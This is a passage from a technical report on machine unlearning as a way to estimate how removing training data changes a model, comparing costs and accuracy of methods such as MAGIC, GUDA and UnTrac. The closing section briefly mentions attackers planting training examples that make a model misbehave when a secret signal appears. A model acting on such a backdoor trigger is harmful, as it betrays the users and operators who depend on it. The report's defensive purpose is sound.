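The largest network here is ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters. Both certificates for the full network are too loose to limit the error of an influence estimate. ViT-Tiny has a smaller ε, but at ε = 50 an event with a tiny but nonzero probability after retraining could still happen almost every time after deletion. Koloskova and colleagues' certificates at ε = 1 are the only ones in the table that meaningfully restrict an average probability. The largest network they certified in full, without a frozen public part, has 20,000 parameters.

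All of these experiments used image classifiers, so none of them provides a certificate for a pretrained language model. Koloskova and colleagues' approach to ResNet-18 would transfer most easily, by freezing the language model and certifying an adapter. Such a certificate would cover documents used only to train the adapter. If the company's twelve documents were in the pretraining data, the company would need a certificate for the whole model.

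Certified unlearning would be much harder in a model with seven billion parameters than in ViT-Tiny. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so with the same noise per parameter, the vector would be about 36 times as long. Measuring Δ would take 20 pretraining runs, while answering the company's question directly takes one retraining run per seed. Dolgova and Stich describe certified unlearning as limited in very large models or when ε must be small.

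### Accuracy as influence estimates

The results for the damped Newton step include a direct test of influence. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the 1,000 removed images before deletion, after deletion and after retraining. The change from before deletion to after retraining is the group influence of those images on their own accuracy, and the change from before to after deletion is the estimate of that influence.

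| Data | True change, percentage points | Estimated change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | −5.3 | −0.1 |
| House numbers | −1.4 | −0.8 |

The estimate misses nearly all of the effect on CIFAR-10. Heavy damping is a likely reason, since this network used λ = 200. In the two-weight example, a damping of 200 would change ab from 1 to 0.998 instead of 0.9, which is 2% of the required change. On the house numbers, accuracy on the retained images also fell by 0.4 points after deletion, although retraining raised it by 0.7. Up to half of the estimated effect there may therefore be general damage to the network. The results are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of up to 3.6 points on the removed images, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

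After noisy fine-tuning to remove the influence of 5,000 random training images, ViT-Tiny's accuracy rose from 88% to 89.9%. The extra fine-tuning probably caused the gain, but an analyst who compared the two numbers would conclude that those images had been harming the network.

An empty deletion on the full training set would separate the two effects, but the remaining difference would still be hard to measure. Final accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.56 points across runs. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.05 points would take about 250 runs with the forget set and 250 without it. At 91 seconds per run, that is nearly 13 hours for one forget set. Removing twelve examples would probably change accuracy by less than 0.05 points, which is five images in a test set of 10,000.

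For ViT-Tiny at ε = 50, the formula gives each parameter noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 at each step. Over the whole network, the noise vector has a length of more than 100, while the distance it has to hide is 0.25. Leaving out the noise helps for convex models but not for noisy fine-tuning, where the noise removes the forget set's traces. Without it, the procedure is ordinary fine-tuning on the retained set, with no guarantee that it approaches the retrained network.

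Rewinding without noise is the most useful of these methods for an analyst. It also loses its certificate, but it follows the original training procedure and becomes full retraining if the company rewinds to the start. The company can repeat the deletion from progressively earlier checkpoints, using the same batches wherever possible, and see whether the estimated influence settles. A stable estimate could still be wrong, because the network may have learned from the twelve documents before the earliest checkpoint tested. Retraining fully for a few forget sets would show how often stable estimates are wrong.

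## The total cost of estimating many removals

Most deletion methods require extra work before the first deletion, such as running a special training procedure, computing an inverse Hessian or saving checkpoints. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how many forget sets the company wants to test.

### The break-even point

Let one ordinary training run be the unit of cost, and let e be the cost of evaluating one model. To measure the influence of N forget sets by retraining, the company trains and evaluates N + 1 models, at a total cost of

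(N + 1)(1 + e)

With deletion, the company pays u up front and c for each deletion. The up-front cost covers training the original model, which may take longer than usual, and any precomputation. The total is

u + cN + (N + 1)e

Evaluation costs the same either way, so deletion is cheaper when

N > (u − 1)/(1 − c)

provided that c is below 1. If the company has already trained an ordinary model and must train a second one that allows deletion, the condition becomes N > u/(1 − c). Averaging over several seeds multiplies both totals equally and doesn't move the break-even point.

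As the number of removals N grows, the factor by which unlearning reduces total compute compared with retraining approaches (1 + e)/(c + e), where c is the compute for one deletion and e is the compute for evaluating one model, both as fractions of a training run. If evaluating a model takes a thousandth of the compute of a training run, no deletion method can reduce the total by more than a factor of about 1,000.

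The table applies the formula to three cases from earlier sections and leaves out evaluation. For forests, c is one divided by the published speed-up. The network has 50 slices per shard.

| | DaRE forest, particle collisions | Logistic regression, MNIST 3 or 8 | Network in 20 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 1.3 hours | 15.6 seconds | 1 run |
| Up-front cost, u | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
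| Cost per deletion, c | 0.00006 | 0.0026 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 removals by retraining | 54 days | 4.3 hours | 1,001 runs |
| 1,000 removals by deletion | 1.4 hours | 56 seconds | 35 runs |

In all three cases, even the first deletion saves time. Brophy and Lowd prove that training a DaRE forest takes the same order of time as training a standard one, and they found the overhead of storing the extra counts negligible. Sharding doesn't change the number of examples processed in training, and the random term in the logistic regression adds almost no work.

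The savings in practice are smaller than the table suggests. For leave-one-out influence, copying the 44-gigabyte forest before each deletion takes 4.4 seconds at, say, 10 gigabytes per second. That is about 15 times as long as the deletion itself and raises the total for 1,000 removals to 2.6 hours. For the logistic regression, evaluation can take more computation than deletion. One deletion with the Sherman–Morrison formula takes about 0.6 million multiplications, but scoring 2,000 test images with the new weights takes about 1.6 million, so a faster deletion method would hardly reduce the total.

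For the sharded network, the saving is at most a factor of about 29, and it falls to about two when the forget set contains twelve scattered documents. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) calls this rapid loss of efficiency the critical drawback of sharding.

Some methods must estimate many more removals before they break even with retraining. Measured against one model trained on everyone's data, SIFT-Masks has u = 12.5 and c = 0.025 for 500 users, so it breaks even at the twelfth user. ViT-Tiny with noise added one block at a time needs 20 extra training runs, so it breaks even at 21 similar forget sets.

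### Costs and limits by class of model

The next table collects the figures for each class of model. It expresses compute as a share of one training run, and n is the number of training examples.

| Model and method | Cost per deletion | Storage | Guarantee | Size of forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | about 1/n | Square of the number of weights | Exact | Any, if the retained set still determines the weights |
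| Nearest neighbours | Almost nothing | The training set | Exact | Any |
| DaRE forest | 1/257 on average, from 1/6 to 1/12,232 | 6 to 26 times that of a standard forest | Exact, apart from a gap in the proof | Any, but retraining is faster for large groups |
| Network in 20 shards | 3.4% | 1,000 checkpoints | Exact for the ensemble | Up to about 60 scattered examples |
| Merged models, one per user | 2.5% | One mask per user | Exact for the merged model | Any number of whole users |
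| Convex model, Newton step | 1/880 to 1/260 | Square of the number of weights | Error limit, or a certificate with noise | Small groups, as the limit grows with the square of the size |
| Convex model, gradient descent | 17% to 59% | One model | Error limit, or a certificate with noise | 1% of the data, at a third of a run or more |
| Deep network, noisy fine-tuning | 77% to 94% | One model | Certificate, but the noise hides small effects | 10% of the data |

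Deletion takes the least compute in models that were already quick to train. For deep networks, where a substitute for retraining would be most useful, the company can save a modest amount of compute with an ensemble or almost none with a single network.

Boosted trees are missing from the table because no deletion method for them is both accurate and fast. Brophy and colleagues recommend BoostIn instead, which adapts TracIn to trees by assuming, as LeafRefit does, that removals leave every split unchanged. It was more than 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence, an earlier method with the same assumption. They compared accuracy by removing or relabelling each method's top-ranked examples, retraining, and measuring how much the predictions changed. In most of these tests, BoostIn did better on average than the other methods. However, its scores are of little use for estimating the effect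 of removing a single example, because leave-one-out retraining had a very low correlation with every other method.

### Which influence measures suit deletion

Deletion works best for estimating leave-one-out influence, because each removal takes only one example out of the original model, so errors stay small and don't accumulate. For the MNIST task, which has about 12,000 training images, producing all the leave-one-out models takes eight minutes by deletion and 52 hours by retraining.

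Feldman and Zhang's subsampling leaves out 30% of the data for each model, and unlearning that much saves little in most classes of model. In the gradient descent example with 100,000 examples, removing 30,000 could move the minimum by up to 43, while a fresh start is at most 100 from the minimum. Starting from the old model would take about 1,070 steps instead of 1,150. In forests, deletion would take longer than retraining. Even in the smallest dataset that Brophy and Lowd used, 30% of the training data is more than 3,000 examples, and DaRE deletes only 257 on average in the time of one retraining. Unlearning still saves a little in least squares, since subtracting 30% of the examples from the stored totals takes less than half the work of adding up the other 70%.

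The company seldom needs to combine the two. It can measure leave-one-out influence directly if deletion takes very little time, and subsampling may be the better choice if deletion takes longer. For 50,000 images, computing every leave-one-out model for one seed with a 20-shard network takes about as much work as 1,700 training runs. Feldman and Zhang's subsampling uses 4,000 models, each trained on 70% of the data, which takes the equivalent of 2,800 runs and already averages over seeds. Repeating the sharded calculation for a second seed would bring its total to about 3,400 runs, more than subsampling needs.

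To estimate Shapley values, the company can go through each random ordering backwards, starting with the model trained on all the data and deleting one example at a time. The drop in performance after each deletion is the deleted example's contribution for that ordering. The first ordering takes one training run and n deletions instead of n training runs, and later orderings can start from the same full model.

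Deleting training points one by one with an exact unlearning method gives the same answer as retraining after each removal. It is still slow, because the estimates usually need about n orderings of the n training points. For the MNIST task, that means 144 million deletions, which would take 67 days at 0.04 seconds each. Retraining would take about 36 years, even allowing for training sets that are half the full size on average.

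With approximate methods, errors accumulate as examples are removed one after another. In the earlier logistic regression with 60,000 images, the limit on the error after 1,000 Newton steps is about 0.28, more than 80 times the largest shift that removing one example can cause. The real error is probably much smaller, but the proof no longer rules out an error much larger than the effect being estimated. The company can prevent most of this accumulation by computing the full gradient of the retained set before each step, so that the step also corrects errors left by earlier ones. This requires a pass through the data for each step.

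Hammoudeh and Lowd describe work by Kwon and Zou showing that training noise affects influence estimates more in large training sets than in small ones. The most reliable contributions therefore come from small training sets. A backward ordering reaches these last, after errors have built up, so the errors also do the most harm there.

Unlearning Shapley, the method in *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025), uses unlearning in this way. It values a group of examples by how much performance falls when the trained model unlearns them. The result equals the ordinary Shapley value only if unlearning is perfect. The method uses approximate unlearning for speed, which, according to the paper, can hardly erase a group completely without affecting what the model learned from other data. Incomplete erasure makes the group look less valuable, while damage to the rest of the model makes it look more valuable.

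### Estimates that never build the reduced model

Many attribution methods predict the change in a measurement directly, without computing the reduced model. The influence function is the classic example, and it is usually accurate enough for convex models with many more training examples than weights.

In deep networks, the inverse Hessian is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. EK-FAC assumes the Hessian has a simpler structure. TRAK, a 2023 method by Park and colleagues, treats the network as if it were a logistic regression. It computes the gradient of every training and test example, compresses each gradient with a random projection, and averages the results over several trained models.

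*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It gives each training example a weight, 1 in normal training and 0 if the example is left out. The final measurement, such as the loss on one test example, is then a function of all n weights. MAGIC differentiates this function by going backwards through the whole training run and adding up each example's contribution at every step. The estimated effect of removing a forget set is minus the sum of its members' derivatives.

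MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so it estimates the effect on one particular model. Averaging the estimates over several seeds gives the usual average effect.

The standard test of such methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain the model without each of many random subsets of the training data and compare the true measurements with the predicted ones. The score is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 means that the method puts the subsets in the right order. With a random 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image network, and existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the others did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in absolute terms, but those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders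 of magnitude.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later tested MAGIC on CIFAR-10, where it scored 0.91 with 1% of the training data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it scored above 0.99 in both cases. MAGIC is far more accurate than TRAK, but its accuracy for larger removals varies with the training procedure.

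MAGIC's derivative is exact, but its estimate of a removal is approximate because it extrapolates in a straight line from a weight of 1 to a weight of 0, as the influence function does in least squares. The error is small when each example has little effect on the model.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that whether attribution is valid depends on the training recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point. The estimate then leaves out whatever the model learned from the forget set in those steps.

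### Many forget sets or many measurements

One MAGIC calculation takes as much compute as three to five training runs and estimates how removing any possible forget set would affect one measurement. One deletion handles a single forget set, but the company can then take any measurement it wants on the resulting model. The better choice therefore depends on whether the company has more forget sets or more measurements.

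The question about the twelve documents and the wrong dose involves one forget set and one measurement. Retraining without the documents, with the same seed and data order, takes one more run and gives the exact answer, so MAGIC would take more compute and be less accurate. If the company instead wants to know which of 50,000 documents caused the wrong dose, leave-one-out retraining takes 50,001 runs and MAGIC takes about four. MAGIC also needs fewer runs than the sharded network's 1,700 unless the company has more than about 400 measurements.

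The running times of TRAK and EK-FAC barely depend on the number of test examples. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, Ilyas and Engstrom found both to be 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. Beyond roughly 20 to 100 images, they would be faster than MAGIC but much less accurate.

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs for many measurements. Because differentiation is linear, one backward calculation can cover any weighted combination of measurements. Their methods choose a few combinations and use their derivatives to estimate those of each measurement. SPELL, their better method for predicting removals, scored 0.34 with 50 calculations for 500 CIFAR-10 test images and 0.45 with 100. MAGIC scored 0.91 with 500 calculations. SPELL was more accurate than the alternatives they tested, but much less accurate than MAGIC.

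With 100 calculations, the other method, MAGE, recovered the full table of derivatives with a relative error of only 0.16, but it scored just 0.34 at predicting removals. A few test images with very large derivatives dominate the overall error, so a method that gets those right can have a low overall error and still do badly on most of the others.

Once the leave-one-out models are stored, each new test example requires only one prediction per model, whereas influence functions require another pass over the training gradients, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note. But storing 50,000 versions of a network with ten million parameters would take about two terabytes.

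A company can also use a model with the data deleted to make measurements that have no derivative. MAGIC requires a measurement that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the probability of a given answer. The company has to hold a long conversation with an actual model to find out whether it would still advise a patient to call a doctor at some point.

### Groups whose members interact

MAGIC, TRAK and influence functions estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members, so they can miss the joint effect of two identical documents. Deleting both documents would reveal that effect. The linear datamodeling score wouldn't expose this problem, because it uses randomly chosen subsets, which seldom contain both copies.

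The company can measure the interaction between two examples with three deletions, one for each example and one for the pair:

interaction = I({i, j}) − I({i}) − I({j})

where I is the influence of the set in brackets. For a method that adds up separate effects, this is always zero. For the twelve documents, 78 deletions give the interactions of all 66 pairs. Deleting each of the 4,095 possible groups gives an exact Shapley value for every document, with the twelve documents as the players and the rest of the data always present. In a logistic regression like the one for MNIST, this would take under three minutes at 0.04 seconds per deletion, compared with nearly 18 hours of retraining.

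In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proposes a method that can capture interactions without a separate deletion for each group. Like MAGIC, it treats the measurement as a function of the example weights, but it also uses second and higher derivatives. The second derivatives alone have n² entries, so storing all the derivatives is impractical. The method instead repeats training many times, tracking derivatives in a random direction, and combines the results to predict the effect of a particular removal. The company doesn't have to choose the forget set or the measurement in advance.

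The number of repetitions grows with the inverse square of the error. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 requires the work and storage of about 100 trained models, and an error of 0.01 requires that of 10,000. The method would begin to save computation over retraining at roughly the same numbers of forget sets. The guarantee depends on the assumption that higher derivatives shrink quickly, which Gunn checked only in a few experiments with a very small language model.

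For now, the company could use MAGIC to choose candidates and retraining to test them. One MAGIC calculation ranks every document by its estimated effect on the wrong dose. The company then groups related documents near the top of the ranking and retrains without each group. With ten groups, the whole search takes about 15 training runs. The company should also search the data for near-duplicates and test those together, so that it doesn't miss two copies that both rank near the bottom.

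## Predicting removals from large models without certified deletion

For a single large network, the available certificates are too loose, or require too much noise, to give useful influence estimates. Researchers have therefore tried uncertified unlearning. They unlearn a group of examples from the trained model and compare the model before and after. For some groups, they also retrain without the group to check the estimate. Since no proof limits the error, the company can trust the estimates only as far as these checks support them.

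### Unlearning groups of images with GUDA

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), from Sony AI, describes a method of this kind for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. The method estimates which group of training images, such as an artistic style, contributed most to a generated image. Measuring this directly requires retraining one model per group. GUDA instead trains a single model on all the data and unlearns each group from a separate copy.

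For a generated image x and a group k, the quantity to estimate is

ELBO(x; θ) − ELBO(x; θ₋ₖ)

where θ₋ₖ stands for the parameters after training without group k. The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the image. The exact probability takes a long time to compute, but the ELBO requires only a measure of how well the model removes noise from the image at many noise levels. A positive difference means that the group made the image more probable. With the negative of the ELBO as the loss, this is the usual definition of influence.

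GUDA computes the same difference using the unlearned model instead of the retrained one. The company can store the unlearned models and use them to score any number of images. A language model would not need an ELBO, because it directly gives the probability of an answer such as the wrong dose.

The unlearning loss is a weighted sum of a preservation loss and a forget loss. The preservation loss penalises changes in the model's noise predictions on retained images. The forget loss, adapted from an earlier method called ReTrack, trains the model to recover similar retained images from noisy versions of images in the group. If the group is horses, the model might be trained to recover images of deer and dogs from a noisy photograph of a horse. The forget loss weights each retained image in proportion to the probability that adding noise to it would have given the same noisy picture. These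 probabilities fall quickly with distance, so GUDA uses only the ten nearest images.

ReTrack's targets are what a model trained without horses would learn to produce. In its full form, the forget loss equals the ordinary training loss on the retained set, up to a constant, so minimising it completely would amount to retraining. GUDA omits a correction factor, uses only ten neighbours, fine-tunes only briefly and adds the preservation loss. Murata and colleagues give no formal bound on the error from these changes.

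### How often GUDA agrees with retraining

The first test used CIFAR-10, with each of its ten classes as a group. Murata and colleagues trained ten models, each without one class. They generated 2,048 images from the full model and counted how often each method's most influential class matched the one found by retraining. The second test used 16 artistic styles and 320 images.

| Method | Same top class, CIFAR-10 | Time | Same top style, 16 styles | Time |
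|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 h 2 min | 45.6% | 8 h 54 min |
| GUDA with another forget loss (ESD) | 61.9% | 1 h 33 min | – | – |
| DAS, a gradient-based method | 71.6% | 35 h 24 min | – | – |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | under 1 min | 33.8% | under 1 min |
| Random guessing | 10% | – | 6.3% | – |
| Retraining | – | 207 h 47 min | – | 46 h 8 min |

On CIFAR-10, GUDA was about 100 times faster than retraining because unlearning a class took 20 passes through the data, compared with 2,400 for training from scratch. Scoring the images took 55 minutes with either method, so GUDA's advantage shrinks as the number of images to score grows. With ten times as many images, GUDA would be about 21 times faster.

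GUDA's lead over DAS is about the size of the sampling error, although GUDA was 17 times faster. Image similarity, which compares the generated image with the images in each class and ignores the generative model, still agrees with retraining on two-thirds of images. Most generated pictures of horses presumably depend most on the training pictures of horses, which can be guessed without unlearning.

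Agreement depended heavily on the forget loss and the settings. Replacing ReTrack with ESD, a concept-erasure method that pushes the model's predictions away from those it would make for the class, lowered agreement from 72.7% to 61.9%, below that of image similarity. A method can stop a model from drawing horses and still poorly predict what the model would have drawn if it had been trained without them. Halving the number of passes lowered agreement to 61.0%, and reducing the weight of the forget loss to a tenth lowered it to 52.0%. Without retrained models to compare with, the company would have no reliable way to choose between these settings.

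For the artistic styles, Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pretrained text-to-image model, on 60 styles and unlearned 16 of them one at a time. The retained set has no prompts that describe the removed style, so it has no matching examples to use as targets in the forget loss. GUDA therefore keeps the prompt's subject and replaces its description of the style. In one example, "dynamic forms" and "energetic composition" become "grayscale", "sketchy" and "soft shading". The unlearned model then learns to respond to the old prompt as the original model responds to the new one.

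Unlearning was only five times faster than retraining in this test, taking 2,000 steps against 10,000, because retraining started from the pretrained model. A company that had to repeat the pretraining would save far more, but it could seldom afford the retraining needed to check the result. The test also measures only the influence of the fine-tuning images. Stable Diffusion's pretraining data probably included cubist paintings, and the model "retrained" without cubism kept whatever it had learned from them.

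Even the ground truth is uncertain, because the difference between two lower bounds need not equal the difference between the probabilities. For CIFAR-10, Murata and colleagues also estimated the probabilities with a slower method. For the same retrained models, the ELBO and the slower method gave the same top class for only 68.3% of the images. GUDA's agreement with the slower method was 64.5%, and DAS's was 63.9%. Some of GUDA's apparent errors may therefore come from how the retrained models were scored.

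### Unlearning whole datasets from language models

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) uses a simpler procedure called UnTrac. It raises the model's loss on the dataset to be removed by gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. The dataset's estimated influence is the resulting rise in loss on a test text.

They pretrained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on eight collections of text, including Wikipedia, news and books. To measure the true influence of each collection, they trained another model without it for the same number of steps. That model saw more text from the other collections, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing a collection rather than only removing it. The test texts contained toxic language (ToxiGen), gender stereotypes (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA).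 The table shows the correlation between estimated and true influence. UnTrac-Inv is a faster variant that unlearns the test text instead of the training collections.

| Test text and size of collections | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | Best of five older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, equal | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| WinoBias, equal | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA, equal | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ToxiGen, unequal | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
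| WinoBias, unequal | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA, unequal | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Both variants had only positive correlations, whereas TracIn had one negative correlation and each of the other older methods had at least two. But each correlation was calculated from eight collections, which Isonuma and Titov acknowledge is too few for statistical significance. They split the test texts into parts and averaged the correlations, which reduces the noise from the choice of text but doesn't add collections. They also chose the settings using ToxiGen, so the other two texts are a fairer test.

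Another experiment tested whether unlearning only disrupts the format of the answers. T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters, learned two small tasks, naming the next number and counting the letters in a word, each in one version with answers in numerals and another with answers in words. When the test task was to give the next number in numerals, UnTrac rated both versions of the next-number task as more influential than both versions of the letter-counting task. Retraining gave the same result, so the answer format did not distort UnTrac's ranking here.

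Gradient ascent is a crude substitute for retraining. It has no natural stopping point, because the loss on the removed data can keep rising. It also lacks the inverse Hessian, by which a Newton step multiplies the forget set's gradient. Adam may partly compensate for this by scaling each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, which may explain why UnTrac's correlation on ToxiGen was 0.42 with Adam but −0.15 with plain gradient steps.

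Gradient ascent can also damage a model's performance on the retained data. Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, report results on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. After gradient ascent on 10% of the data, the model's answers to the retained questions scored 0.18 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The score was 22.40 when they gave less weight to examples whose gradients aligned with those of the retained data. An analyst who used the first model in place of retraining would conclude that removing 10% of the data destroys nearly all performance on the rest.

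UnTrac is partly protected from this problem because it compares collections, and damage that is the same for every collection doesn't change their order. A company asking about only one forget set doesn't have that protection.

### Unlearning the output instead of the data

UnTrac needs a separate unlearning run for each collection, which would be far too slow for single examples. UnTrac-Inv unlearns the test text once and measures how much the loss rises on each collection. This reversal works because the influence function's estimate for a training example and a test example,

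g_testᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

stays the same if the two examples change places. For a small enough step, it therefore makes no difference which of them the company unlearns. With longer unlearning the two results drift apart. In the OPT experiments, UnTrac-Inv improved for the first few passes and then got worse.

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reversal to generated images. Its method raises the model's loss on the generated image, then ranks the training images by how much their losses rise. To protect unrelated concepts, it limits how much it changes the parameters that matter for the training data in general. It also updates only the layers that connect words to parts of the image.

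Wang and colleagues tested their method using about 100,000 captioned photographs. They removed the highest-ranked training images, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new model could still produce the generated image from the same text and starting noise. They had to repeat this for every generated image and every method they compared. They report that their method found influential images more effectively than earlier methods did.

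The method did badly when Murata and colleagues adapted it to the 16 artistic styles by adding up its scores within each style. Its top style matched the one from retraining for 4.7% of the images, slightly below random guessing, and it took about 29 minutes per image. They used only 20 of the 400 training images in each style, and the method was designed to find single images, so this result is little evidence of how well it does that. The result does suggest that adding up scores for single images is a poor way to estimate the influence of a group. Murata and colleagues also cite Choi and colleagues (2025), who use unlearning to trace the output of text-to-music models to single training examples.

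Unlearning the output is efficient when the company has one output and many possible sources. Like MAGIC, it needs a new calculation for each output and does not produce a model with the suspected data removed.

### A bound for one fixed training run

Gunn's method tracks derivatives through many repetitions of training. Its theorem holds the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice fixed, and limits the error in predicting one measurement on the model that the same run would have produced without the forget set. An unlearning certificate compares distributions over models, so the company needs a guarantee like Gunn's for questions about the model now in use.

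Let wᵢ be the fraction of example i that training ignores, so that wᵢ is 0 in ordinary training and 1 if the example is left out. The measurement is then a function f of all n fractions, and its Taylor series is

f(w) = f(0) + Σ aᵢwᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

The numbers aᵢ describe the effect of each example separately, and MAGIC uses only these. The numbers bᵢⱼ describe how pairs of examples interact, and later terms describe interactions within larger groups.

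Gunn's method avoids computing these numbers one by one. It draws k random lists of n complex numbers ψᵢ and, for each list, repeats the training with wᵢ = zψᵢ, where z remains a symbol. Every quantity in the training run becomes a polynomial in z, cut off after the zˢ term, and the program stores the final parameters in this form. Calculating with polynomials multiplies the work of each training run by a factor of order s log s.

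To predict a removal, the program applies the measurement to the stored polynomials. The coefficient of z is Σ aᵢψᵢ, which mixes the effects of all the examples. To isolate example 5, the program multiplies this coefficient by n and by the complex conjugate of ψ₅, then averages over many random lists. The term for example 5 averages to a₅ and the others average to zero. The coefficient of z² gives the interactions between pairs in the same way.

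The averaging leaves noise that is large compared with the influence of most single examples. For the separate effects, the noise after k runs is about √(Σaᵢ²)/√k when the forget set is one example, while the size of a typical aᵢ is √(Σaᵢ²)/√n. The noise therefore falls below a typical effect only when k exceeds n, which is about as many runs as leave-one-out retraining takes. The method is better suited to examples or groups with unusually large effects.

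The theorem requires the later terms of the series to shrink quickly, an assumption that Gunn calls stability. For every distance B, the terms of order r must have a combined size of at most α(B)/B^r, where the function α describes how strongly the measurement responds to changes in the data. The prediction error for d removed examples is then at most

ε · α(4√d)

except with a small probability δ. The number ε is thus a fraction of α(4√d), not the error itself. For twelve documents, the company would need to know α at a distance of about 13.9, although removing them moves the weights by only √12, or about 3.5.

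The earlier figures of 100 training runs for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01 left out constants and logarithmic factors, which are far from negligible. The proof uses

k = 128 ln(2s/δ)/ε²

With δ = 0.01, this comes to about 80,000 runs for ε = 0.1 and more than eight million for ε = 0.01. Fewer runs may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

Gunn tested the assumption on microgpt, a tiny language model, trained for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. The original program needed two changes to make training smoother. The terms of the series did shrink quickly. To test a removal, Gunn used the 18 names containing the letter x as the forget set and measured the loss on the name "max". With 500 random lists, predictions that included interactions were closer to retraining than predictions from separate effects alone. This is encouraging, but it covers one forget set and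 one measurement, and it took 500 training runs to predict the result of one. Gunn didn't study how α changes as the model or the training set grows, which would determine whether the bound is useful for a large model.

### Checking the estimates

All six scores that Murata and colleagues report compare rankings. A ranking is enough for choosing which group to investigate, but it doesn't show the size of an effect. A method that captured only a tenth of every group's influence would still rank the groups perfectly. Underestimates this large do occur. The damped Newton step on CIFAR-10 missed nearly all of the true effect. To learn whether the wrong dose would disappear, the company should compare the estimated probability with the probability after retraining.

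Rankings can also mislead if the score weights every position equally. On the artistic styles, unlearning the generated image had a higher rank correlation with retraining than image similarity did (0.147 against 0.117), even though it almost never ranked the right style first.

Random variation between training runs limits how low the measured error can go. If retraining with different seeds gives accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.56 points, as with ViT-Tiny, even a perfect estimate of the average will typically differ from a single retrained model's accuracy by about that much. A comparison with one retrained model can't show whether the error comes from the estimate or the seed. This makes GUDA's 72.7% hard to interpret. GUDA would be close to the best achievable result if a second set of retrained models gave the same top class as the first for about 75% of the images, but it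 would be making many real errors if the two sets agreed on 98%. Murata and colleagues don't report this agreement rate, and measuring it would take about another 200 hours. The variation may be small for diffusion models, since Wang and colleagues cite evidence that two such models, trained separately on the same data, produce very similar images from the same noise.

Falling accuracy on the forget set is a common but unreliable sign of successful unlearning. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* that if the forget set is a random sample of the training data, the retrained model's expected accuracy on it equals its accuracy on new data. This is because the retrained model has never seen the forget set, and nothing else distinguishes those examples from new ones.

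Suppose an image classifier labels all its training images correctly and 93% of new ones. If it is retrained without 5,000 random training images, it should label about 93% of those correctly, a drop of about 7 points. An unlearning method that lowers accuracy on those images to 60% has damaged the model, and would give an estimated drop of 40 points.

The rule applies only to random forget sets. If the company removes every photograph of a horse, the retrained classifier has no training examples labeled "horse" and misclassifies all of those photographs. The effect of removing twelve documents about one drug is somewhere between these two cases, and the company can measure it only by retraining.

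Wu and colleagues therefore score a method by how far its model differs from a retrained one. They add up the differences in accuracy on the forget set, the retained set and the test set, and in how well an attacker can recognise training examples. Forgetting too much and forgetting too little both count as errors.

They used this score to test Deep Perturbation Learning, which alters training images in directions derived from influence functions. The public code calculated the changes for transformed images but applied them to the originals, and its changes to the labels were so small that rounding removed them. After correcting the image error, they compared the method with retraining under the same seeds. It failed as a way to delete data in all three seeds. It passed as a way to preserve accuracy during another unlearning method in only one of the three, so a study with one seed could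 have reached the wrong conclusion.

The company can detect some of the damage from unlearning without retraining. Gunn points out that methods such as gradient ascent can be applied to data that was never in the training set. As a control, the company could unlearn twelve similar drug documents that the model has never seen. Those documents had no influence on the model, so any change in the probability of the wrong dose comes from the procedure. Gradient ascent on an empty forget set wouldn't reveal this damage, because there is no gradient to follow.

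For everything else, the company has to retrain for a random sample of forget sets. If it checks only those with the largest estimates, it will never find one whose influence the method missed. If the estimates for 30 randomly chosen forget sets are all close enough to retraining, the company can be 95% confident that the method fails for fewer than 10% of such sets. Thirty retrainings are worthwhile for checking thousands of estimates, but not for a handful. In the CIFAR-10 test, checking just three of the ten classes by retraining would have taken about 60 hours and reduced GUDA's speed-up from a hundredfold to about threefold.

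## Removing training data for safety reasons

A company may want to remove training data that gives a model dangerous abilities or makes it likely to behave badly. Some documents might teach the model how to make a virus more infectious, or an attacker might have planted examples that make it misbehave whenever a secret signal appears. To decide what to filter out before training, the company has to predict accurately how removing the data would change a few measurements of the model. If it finds the problem only after training, it has to remove the data's effects from the existing model, and the resulting model must be safe to release even if users later try to restore what was removed.

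### Filtering hazardous text before training

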